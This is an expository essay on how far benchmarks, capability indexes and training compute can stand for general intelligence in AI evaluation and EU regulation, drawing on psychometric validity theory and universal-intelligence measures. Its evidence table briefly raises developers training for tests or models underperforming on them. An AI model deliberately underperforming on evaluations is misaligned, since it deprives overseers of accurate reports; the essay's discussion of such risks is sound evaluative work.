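# Partial measures of general intelligence: how far they can be trusted in evaluating AI and in policy

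## What a partial measure of general intelligence is and what makes it valid

General intelligence is the capacity to do well across many kinds of mental task. Nobody can observe it directly or test every task that might count towards it. Anyone who wants to compare people or AI models on it therefore relies on a partial measure, which samples only some of the abilities concerned. Examples include an IQ test, an exam for AI models, and an average of several exams. European law already names benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) among the tools for deciding which AI models carry extra legal duties, so it can matter a good deal whether a partial measure adequately represents general intelligence.

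Suppose a regulator must decide whether a new model is among the most capable in existence, and has four benchmark scores to go on. MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions with ten answer options each. GPQA-diamond contains science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. The hardest level of MATH contains difficult mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combined the four into one number, with each benchmark score running from 0 to 1:

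Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that varies most across the tested models. Purely for illustration, the proposal set the threshold at the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was 0.99. Eight of the other 32 models in the trial scored higher. Calculating such a score is easier than establishing what a regulator can justifiably conclude from it.

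### Constructs, indicators, proxies and criteria

General capability, which is what the regulator cares about, is a construct, an attribute that people postulate to make sense of what they observe. Each benchmark score is an indicator, an observable sign of the construct. A criterion is an outcome that the score should predict, such as how well the model does a programmer's job over a month. A proxy is any quantity that someone uses in place of one that is harder to observe.

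Partial measures of AI capability come in three kinds. A single benchmark, such as GPQA-diamond, samples one narrow area of ability. A capability index, such as the formula above, combines several benchmark scores into one number, which requires choosing both the tests and their weights. An input proxy measures what goes into building a model and doesn't test its abilities. The usual example is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act, in the text at ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Much of the appeal of this measure is that a developer can calculate it without testing the model. But as Hobbhahn and colleagues point out, capability also depends heavily on the quality of the training data, which training compute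 doesn't measure.

### How the idea of validity developed

For much of the early twentieth century, psychologists judged an intelligence test by its correlation with an outside criterion, such as teachers' opinions of their pupils. This method works when the criterion is what the tester wants to know. An employer who wants to predict factory output doesn't need to know what a block-stacking test measures, as long as it predicts output. But the method works badly when no available criterion is better than the test itself.

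Cronbach and Meehl (1955) took up this harder situation in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Their example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations become relevant, such as that it measures academic ambition. The investigator therefore looks at what else the test correlates with. It correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern is what we would expect if the test measured proneness to anxiety, but not if it measured academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that link constructs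 to each other and to observations, and they hold that a construct gets its meaning only from this network.

People can come to trust a measure over the criterion that first justified it. They first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot, and today nobody corrects a thermometer by touch. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale won acceptance because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgments. By the 1950s, however, if three teachers complained about a child with an IQ of 135, a psychologist would look for the explanation in the child's study habits or in the teachers rather than in the test. People could likewise come to trust a capability index over experts' impressions of AI models, but only if it built up a similar record of successful predictions.

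Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough bounds on validity. Suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. These bounds put that share between 36% and 84%. Few psychologists have estimated even a range this wide. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that researchers use the term "construct validity" freely but seldom quantify it, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

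Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, built a theory on that idea. On this account, validity is a judgement about how well evidence and reasoning support a particular interpretation of a score and the actions based on it, so the same score can be valid for one use and invalid for another. Messick also included the social consequences of testing in this judgement, but harm from a test counts against validity only when it stems from a fault in the measurement.

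Michael Kane turned this view into a procedure in 1992. The tester writes out the chain of assumptions that leads from score to decision, then gathers evidence where the chain looks weakest. Messick describes how Kane applied it to a test that places students in either calculus or remedial algebra, and identified seven assumptions. For the four-benchmark score, the assumptions would be roughly that the marking was right and the model had a fair chance to answer, that it would score about the same on fresh questions of the same type, that models that do well on such questions also do well on the rest of what "capable" covers, and that GPT-4o's score is the right cutoff.

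Messick objected that Kane's example skipped an assumption that also matters here. A simple total lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, which may or may not suit the decision. In the trial data of Hobbhahn and colleagues, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11, above the line. It trailed GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro (71.4% against 73.5%) and on HumanEval (82.3% against 90.2%), but a lead of almost 13 points in mathematics more than made up for this. The formula simply assumes a rate of exchange between skills. Whether Qwen2.5-72B is the more capable model depends on whether strength in mathematics really can make up for weakness in programming.

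The main dissent comes from Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On their view, validity has little to do with judgements or uses, and validation research should study how the attribute produces the answers instead of collecting correlations with other attributes.

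This standard is demanding, and some measures of AI fail it. Training compute fails because more compute produces more capability, not the other way round. Compute may be a decent predictor of capability, but on this definition it cannot be a measurement of it. A capability index also fails if "general capability" is just a name for the average score. The average is calculated from the scores and does not cause them, just as a consumer price index does not cause the price of bread.

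For a narrow forecast, the regulator probably doesn't need to answer the question raised by Borsboom and colleagues. If a score has reliably predicted some outcome, it is useful for that outcome whatever lies behind it. The question matters when the regulator wants to generalise to untested tasks. A common cause behind the scores would be a reason to expect the pattern to continue there, while an average alone provides no such reason. Still, the main professional bodies in testing endorse the use-based view, in which validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a score. This view also suits the regulator's problem better, since the same index might be good enough for deciding which models to examine more closely but far too weak for declaring one safe.

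### Two faults, and the difference between validity and reliability

Messick traced invalidity to two faults and held that both affect every assessment. In construct underrepresentation, the measure leaves out part of what it should capture. The four benchmarks, for example, contain no images and no tasks that last days. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than what the test should measure affects the scores. This can make a test too hard for some, as when a history exam penalises poor readers, or too easy, as when some candidates have seen the questions before.

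In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, came 31st of 33, with a score of −2.66. DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, came fifth. R1 kept reaching its text limit before it could submit an answer. The proposal describes this as a known failure of a proof of concept, but a regulator who saw only the total score would have placed R1 among the weakest models on the list.

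This example also shows why reliability is not enough. A reliable measure gives much the same result on another occasion, with another marker or with another sample of similar questions. If someone had rerun R1 under the same limit, it would presumably have failed in the same way, giving a consistent score and a wrong conclusion. Repeating a test averages out random error but does not remove construct-irrelevant variance, which is as stable as the ability itself. Cronbach and Meehl noted that high consistency among the questions can even be a bad sign if the construct is supposed to be varied.

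What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. The text limit distorted R1's result if "capable" means able to solve the problem given enough room, but running out of room was a genuine failure if it means able to solve the problem within a limit. So the regulator cannot identify either fault without first defining general intelligence.

### Four things people mean by general intelligence

People use the phrase in at least four ways, and the four-benchmark score is partial in a different way under each.

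They often mean breadth of competence. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as Hobbhahn and colleagues quote it, includes "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks." *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* likewise proposes to score models in four cognitive domains and combine the results into a measure of generality. In this sense, the four benchmarks are partial because they leave out whole areas of competence, and the remedy is to add tests from those areas.

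Psychologists often use "general intelligence" to mean a common factor. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a general factor, usually written *g*, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of this shared variation. Missing regions matter less under this definition. If scores on image tasks rise and fall with the same factor, four text-based tests may be enough to locate a model on it. The measure's validity depends on how closely the tests track the factor. In the trial, the first principal component accounted for 69% of the variance in the four scores, leaving a good part of the differences between models unexplained.

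It is also hard to know what the factor is. Cronbach and Meehl imagine an investigator who finds a large common factor in tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block-design test with instructions given in mime turns out to depend heavily on the same factor, which makes that conclusion doubtful. A factor common to four benchmarks that all involve reading and writing text could likewise be skill with text or something broader.

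Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills: how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise it by writing in knowledge or adding training data. In Chollet's extreme example, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one could master any video game if given unlimited examples, yet it would learn almost nothing that carries over to another game. In his formal version, an intelligent system produces a "skill program" during training and the frozen program is then evaluated, so a benchmark score measures the program's skill rather than the intelligence of the process that produced it.

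Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point with simple algebra. Let S(t) be a system's score at time t. The relevant quantity is the rate of learning since a starting time t₀, which is (S(t) − S(t₀)) / (t − t₀). A person's present score is a rough guide to this rate because people start from fairly similar points, but computer systems do not. Suppose that two models both score 70, but one rose from 20 after a thousand examples and the other from 60 after a million. Their benchmark results are identical, although the first learned much faster. The four scores therefore omit the starting point and the amount of practice, which are needed to measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, and adding more benchmarks of the same design would not supply them.

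In its broadest sense, general intelligence means success across all environments. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some seventy definitions into one, which Chollet quotes, describing intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version includes every environment that a computer could simulate. Any finite set of tests is a tiny sample of that infinite collection, and these four tests closely resemble each other, since in each the model receives a problem and returns an answer. How well they measure general intelligence then depends on how much weight each environment gets. Chollet rejects the idea of one absolute scale for this reason. An athlete can be generally fit and still be unable to function on the surface of Venus, and human intelligence is likewise general only over the range of tasks that matter to humans.

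Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six definitions and proposes another based on prediction. Chen draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who found that people arguing about "probability" were often talking about two separate things, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, which no broader concept could unite. In some disputes over whether a benchmark measures general intelligence, people likewise seem to mean different things by "intelligence".

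### Matching evidence to claims

Because validity depends on the claim, different claims need different evidence. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) offers a procedure for working out what evidence a claim about AI needs. The evaluator states the claim and decides whether it is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which can't. If the claim is about exactly what the benchmark measures, the evaluator mainly has to show that the questions cover the subject and that the result holds in other settings. If it is about some other measurable outcome, the most important evidence is that the score predicts that outcome. A claim about a construct needs the most evidence, including some account of how the construct relates to other things.

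Their worked example considers three claims that might be based on a model's accuracy on GPQA. The narrowest is that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A broader claim is that it can answer questions in specialised science generally, whatever their format. The broadest is that it has general reasoning abilities that extend beyond human specialisms. All three start from the same score, but a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured.

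The table lists the kinds of evidence that Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish, with the form each would take for the four-benchmark score.

| Kind of evidence | General question | For the four-benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Do the tasks cover what belongs to the construct? | Which abilities lie outside exams, mathematics and short programs? |
| Criterion: predictive | Does the score forecast later outcomes? | Do higher-scoring models do better at real work? |
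| Criterion: concurrent | Does it agree with an accepted measure taken under the same conditions? | Would a much longer set of tests rank the models the same way? |
| Construct: structural | Does the scoring fit the structure of the construct? | May mathematics make up for programming? |
| Construct: convergent | Does it correlate with other measures of the same thing? | Do other capability indexes agree? |
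| Construct: discriminant | Can it separate the construct from other things? | Is it partly a measure of having seen the questions? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Do new prompts, tools or text limits change it? |
| Consequential | What follows from using the score? | Will developers train for these four tests, or underperform on them? |

Messick would object to separating these kinds of validity, because he treated all such evidence as aspects of construct validity and explicitly opposed a separate "consequential validity." Salaudeen and colleagues separate them for a practical reason. A score that reliably predicts something useful can be valid for that purpose even while theorists disagree about what it measures. Their approach seems right for AI, where they say nobody has yet worked out an explicit nomological network for constructs such as reasoning.

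The regulator's claim that a model is among the most capable in existence is a claim about a construct, so it is one of the claims that need the most evidence. It also depends on a threshold, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold doesn't suit the purpose or the consequences of misclassification. Mistral's Large model scored 0.94 in the trial, just under GPT-4o's 0.99. Treating the two differently in law would require a reason for putting the threshold between them, which further testing could not provide.

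## Theory: when a part can stand for the whole

A regulator with four benchmark scores usually wants to know about many abilities that nobody has tested. Psychometricians, who study the statistics of mental testing, model this situation with domain sampling. They treat the available tests as a random sample from a hypothetical domain of every test that would count as measuring the ability in question. The reference article *Reliability* traces the idea to work by Jackson in 1939 and Tryon in 1957. The model's main result is a formula for how closely the average of a few tests follows the average of every test in the domain.

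### Drawing tests at random

The derivation takes only a few steps, which the textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* sets out. Put every test on a scale with a variance of 1, and let r be the average correlation between two tests in the domain. The sum of k tests has a variance made up of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, which comes to k(1 + (k − 1)r). By the same count, the sum of all n tests in the domain has variance n(1 + (n − 1)r). Each of the k tests correlates perfectly with itself and r on average with the other n − 1, so the covariance between the two sums is k(1 + (n − 1)r). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations and squaring gives the squared correlation R²:

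R² = k(1 + (n − 1)r) / [n(1 + (k − 1)r)]

As the domain becomes very large, (1 + (n − 1)r)/n approaches r, which leaves:

R = √[kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)]

| Number of tests (k) | R when r = 0.3 | R when r = 0.73 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Suppose an evaluator picks two models at random and gives them both four tests. If scores follow a normal distribution, the model with the higher average score is also better over the whole domain about 79% of the time when the tests correlate with each other at r = 0.3, and about 91% of the time when they correlate at r = 0.73. At r = 0.3, the evaluator would need about 25 tests to do as well as with four tests at r = 0.73.

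The statistical case for partial measures is strongest when abilities rise and fall together, because a handful of tests is then enough and it hardly matters which ones are used. Scores on AI benchmarks tend to correlate positively across models, as *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports for the set it examines.

### Benchmarks are not a random draw

The formula requires random sampling, but nobody chooses benchmarks that way. Developers tend to write tasks that are easy to mark, and evaluators use the benchmarks for which they can find scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many benchmarks into one capability scale. The paper acknowledges that its method needs benchmarks on which enough of the same models have scores, and that the resulting set, though diverse, is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning.

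Suppose, as an extreme case, that half the domain consists of abilities like mathematics and programming, which correlate 0.73 with each other. The other half consists of abilities like running a long project with other people, which also correlate 0.73 with each other but not at all with the first half. An evaluator who takes all four tests from the first half will observe correlations of 0.73 and calculate an R of 0.96. The evaluator cannot tell from the four scores that the true correlation is 0.68 with the whole domain and zero with the untested half.

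A single missing ability is even harder to notice. If 99 of the 100 abilities in a domain correlate 0.73 with each other and the last correlates with none of them, the average correlation is still 0.72. Four tests will still follow the domain average very closely, but they will provide no information about the uncorrelated ability. Such tests are adequate for ranking models in general, but useless to a regulator whose main worry is that one ability.

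McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, defends the idea of a domain as a reasonable foundation for most of test theory, but doubts that writing questions resembles drawing people at random from a population. Test writers probably write their best questions first, so later ones are likely to differ in quality, belong less clearly to the domain and split into subgroups. Some domains also allow few questions. A test on the keys of Beethoven's nine symphonies can have only nine, though Haydn's 104 symphonies might supply enough questions to treat the domain as infinite. To use the formula, an evaluator therefore needs a rule for what belongs to the domain, and there is no agreed rule for general intelligence.

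According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, a finite battery can support conclusions about tasks like its own if the way of generating and sampling questions is defensible. Conclusions about arbitrary tasks need evidence about why the results should extend, which adding more subjects doesn't provide. For example, one study might show that results on benchmark mathematics carry over to unseen textbook problems, and another that results on coding exercises carry over to fixing bugs in a large codebase. Together they still wouldn't show that a model can handle arbitrary tasks, or tasks that combine mathematics and coding.

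### Comparing models that are close together

Even a measure that follows the whole domain well can be poor at comparing similar models. Suppose a score correlates 0.9 with true capability across all the models of the past several years. Then 81% of the variance in capability goes with the score, and the other 19% is scatter that the score doesn't capture. Now look only at the leading models, and suppose their scores are spread only 30% as widely. The variance that goes with the score shrinks by a factor of 0.3², or 0.09, from 0.81 to about 0.073. If the scatter stays at 0.19, the new correlation is:

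√[0.073 / (0.073 + 0.19)] ≈ 0.53

Statisticians call this range restriction. The measure is as accurate as before, but the differences between models are smaller. Under the same assumption of normality, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is the more capable one about 86% of the time in the full set and about 68% among the leaders. If the leaders' spread were only 10% of the original, the correlation would fall to 0.20.

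A capability index can show convincingly that this year's models are far ahead of those from three years ago and still be a weak guide to which of this year's models is best. Evidence for the first claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for the second, because a chart covering many years will show a strong correlation. A regulator who sets a threshold in the middle of the leading group is relying on the weaker correlation within that group.

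The calculation assumes that the scatter is the same size everywhere. The true correlation among leading models could be even lower if they differ in unusual ways, perhaps because each developer trains for different strengths. It could be higher if they are more alike than older models in what the index leaves out.

### Screening and certifying

Regulators often need only a yes or no rather than a ranking. A measure's usefulness then depends on how common the capability they are looking for is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models (5%) have some high level of capability, and a measure flags 90% of the models that have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those that don't (its specificity). It will flag 45 of the 50, but also wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged models (32%) have the capability, while 855 of the 860 cleared models (99%) don't.

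The same measure is therefore good for screening models but not for certifying them. A regulator could sensibly use it to set 860 models aside and examine 140 more closely, but treating all 140 as highly capable would be wrong for two out of three of them.

The 99% figure overstates how good the measure is, because 95% of the models lacked the capability. The measure also missed five of the 50 models that had it, which may be too many if one missed model could do serious harm. The figures also change with the base rate. If half the models have the capability, positive and negative results are each right 90% of the time. If 80% have it, which is conceivable among the newest models from the largest developers, a positive result is right 97% of the time but a negative one only 69%. A regulator who checked the measure on a broad population of models and then applied it to the frontier could therefore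 trust its negative results far too much.

Running a second, equally accurate test on the 140 flagged models would raise the share of positives that are correct to 81%, if its errors were independent of the first test's. The errors wouldn't be independent if both benchmarks had the same blind spot or took questions from the same leaked source.

### What partial coverage can establish

Some conclusions need neither random sampling nor correlations. Suppose a model scores 90 in mathematics, 85 in programming, 80 in science and 40 on images, all on a common scale from 0 to 100. Testing more abilities might reveal a score below 40 or above 90, but the model's lowest score can't end up above 40, nor its highest below 90. The lowest score among the tested abilities is therefore an upper bound on the lowest across all abilities, and the highest tested score is a lower bound on the highest across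 all abilities.

This makes some claims much easier to support than others. One bad result refutes the claim that a model is at least competent at everything, and one strong result shows that it has some very strong ability. Showing that a model has no serious weakness or no dangerous strength would require testing every ability that might be an exception, or having good reason to think the untested abilities resemble the tested ones. The scores also constrain the overall average only loosely. If the construct includes ten equally important abilities and these are four of them, the model's average could be anywhere from 29.5 to 89.5.

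The bounds apply to abilities, so they hold for scores only if the scores are accurate. DeepSeek-R1's low scores, for example, came from a text limit, so it would have been wrong to treat them as a ceiling on its weakest ability. Similarly, if a model had seen the questions in training, its inflated scores could set a false floor under its strongest ability.

### Averaging over every environment

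All of this arithmetic takes the domain as given. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define the domain mathematically, without relying on human exams or human interests. They turned their definition of intelligence as success across many environments into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
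- μ is an environment, which sends the observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
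- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine", which is in effect a programming language.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits gets about a millionth.
- Υ(π), the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

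The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is preferable. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial that continues with 58 fits the four numbers equally well, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want agents to benefit, on average, from preferring simple explanations, as people usually do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

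The formula gives sensible results in simple cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment is fairly complex and has a small weight, and Deep Blue fails in nearly all others. A crude learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments.

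However, nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent. The sum has infinitely many terms, and interactions within each environment can go on forever. Even the individual weights can't be calculated in general, because K is not computable. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces a given result, someone would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that are still running and may never stop. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs will stop.

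Legg and Hutter don't consider a definition of intelligence faulty because it can't be fully tested, and they compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, though in practice they can only check for a finite number of patterns. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed. Similarly, if intelligence were defined as passing certain AI benchmarks, a developer could train a model for those benchmarks.

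### Tests that approximate the formula

Every practical version of the formula therefore tests agents on a sample of environments. An early related test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, uses letter sequences whose complexity has been calculated. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has complexity 9 and continues with m, while "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" has complexity 14 and continues with d. People's results correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But the C-test only tests prediction, so it doesn't cover exploration or planning. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) has since proposed a C-test that uses language models as its reference.

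In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) identify two problems with sampling environments according to Legg and Hutter's weights. The 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the total weight, leaving 5% for all the rest, "where more interesting things might happen." Many simple environments, such as one that always returns the same reward, would also be useless for telling agents apart. Their revised formula measures complexity by running time as well as program length, which makes it computable. They admit only environments in which the agent's actions can still affect its rewards, limit the number of interactions, and take a plain average over the sample. Their "anytime" test also adapts to the level of whoever is taking it, and the examiner can stop it at any moment and get an approximate score, which becomes more accurate with more time.

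Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, uses BF, a programming language with eight symbols. The test generates programs at random, treats each one as an environment, and averages the rewards that an agent earns in them. Random generation produces longer programs less often, so nobody needs to calculate weights. Calculating complexity directly would take a great deal of computation. The C-test had to run more than two trillion programs to do this for a single program of 15 symbols.

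They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. When each trial lasted 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the expected order. From lowest to highest, they were an agent that acted at random, which scored zero; one that only tracked the average reward of each action; three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method; and MC-AIXI, a more advanced agent that builds a model of its environment. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer came first, apparently because it takes a long time to learn its model. So even in this carefully defined domain, the ranking depended on how long the trials lasted.

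AIQ is a rare example of a test that samples its tasks at random, as the domain-sampling formula assumes. There is less evidence that it measures intelligence, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that their results confirm only that the theory behaves as expected. In a related test, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a simple Q-learning program a set of small, randomly generated environments, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns in these environments suited algorithms better than humans. If so, the method of generating tasks was biased even though it looked neutral.

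### The choice of reference machine

The same issue arises in the formula itself, because an environment's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. Environments with a list structure have short programs, and therefore large weights, in a language such as Lisp, which is built around lists, as do environments with logical rules in a language such as Prolog. Changing the language changes any environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but even a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

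Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how strongly an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. AIXI, an idealised agent, gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. But the measure could instead use a machine that gives almost all of the weight to an environment where the first action AIXI would choose leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI's score then falls to nearly zero, although other agents can score nearly 1. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

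One reply is that such machines are perverse and nobody would choose them. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that agents' relative scores can change with the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Legg and Veness found much the same results after varying the size of BF's alphabet and the order of its outputs, which is some evidence for the reply, though they tried only one language. Leike and Hutter agree that some of the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define "natural". Requiring a short translation to some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. Markus Müller tried to find a privileged set of machines mathematically, but proved that his method has no solution.

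*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) suggests symmetry between reward and punishment as one desirable property. On a symmetric machine, the environment that ruins AIXI would have a counterpart of equal weight in which the same first action leads to the maximum reward, so the two would cancel out. This prevents the simplest kind of rigging, but it doesn't determine a single machine. Designers could make both a Lisp-like and a Prolog-like language symmetric, and the two would still favour different agents.

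*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests instead that dependence on the machine could be an advantage. There may be many kinds of intelligence, and an evaluator could choose a machine to suit the kind being measured. To measure chess intelligence, for example, the evaluator could even choose a machine that makes chess-like environments the simplest. This seems the most useful reply for anyone who has to make a decision, but it gives up on a single neutral scale, because the evaluator has to say which environments matter and how much. Legg and Veness suggest that a practical test might use a machine that resembles the real world closely enough for each challenge to appear about as often in the test as in life. They chose BF for their first tests because such a machine would be far harder to build.

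## Coverage studies: what the measures include and leave out

An evaluator who has to decide which abilities matter can start from an existing list. In a coverage study, experts list the parts of a construct, then check which of them a measure samples and how heavily. They can do this before any model takes the test, because they only need the questions. A coverage study can show that a measure omits a part of the construct, but not how much the omission matters, since results on the tested parts might still predict performance on the missing one.

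### How benchmark makers define and sample their subjects

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a small OpenAI model reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these, kept 445, and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how it was scored and what its makers concluded.

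Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that specialists would widely accept.

The sampling was even further from the random draw that the domain-sampling formula assumes. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling of tasks, and 7.0% relied on it alone. Another 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, and 27.0% used such data in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

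Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If one model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 74%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, assuming their errors are independent. The four-point gap could therefore easily be due to chance, which a reader can't tell from the two percentages alone.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they are measuring, keep other skills from affecting the score, draw a representative sample of tasks and admit the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check for leaked questions, compare models statistically, study the models' errors and argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid. Bean and colleagues demonstrated this advice on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They found it generally valid as a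 measure of grade-school mathematics. However, models do noticeably worse on fresh questions of the same type, which suggests that some models had seen the originals. They were more hesitant to treat GSM8K scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. A missing definition is a fault in the paper and doesn't prove that the test is bad. Still, these figures are good reason not to assume that a benchmark covers whatever its title names.

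### The map from human psychology

A regulator interested in general intelligence needs to consider a much wider range of abilities than the maker of a mathematics benchmark does. The most widely used classification of these abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which summarises over a century of factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. It has three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The psychologist Kevin McGrew lists 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces his list.

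In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), including McGrew, turned this map into a measure of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their "AGI Score" has ten domains worth 10% each, and 100% means matching that adult in every domain. The framework specifies tasks for each domain rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best evaluations available at the time. The table shows their results for two OpenAI models, rescaled so that 100 is full marks in each domain.

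| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| AGI Score | 27 | 57 |

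This profile shows what the regulator's four benchmarks miss. MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH and HumanEval mostly test knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 averages 90% in those four domains and 35% in the other six. More exams of the same kind would have made the regulator more confident without revealing the gap.

The zero for long-term memory storage means that neither model could learn something in one session and still know it in the next. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) compare this to amnesia in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. (Khoja also worked on the AGI Score.) A model can seem to remember by keeping a long conversation in its working memory, but Khoja and Hiscott consider this impractical over weeks or months.

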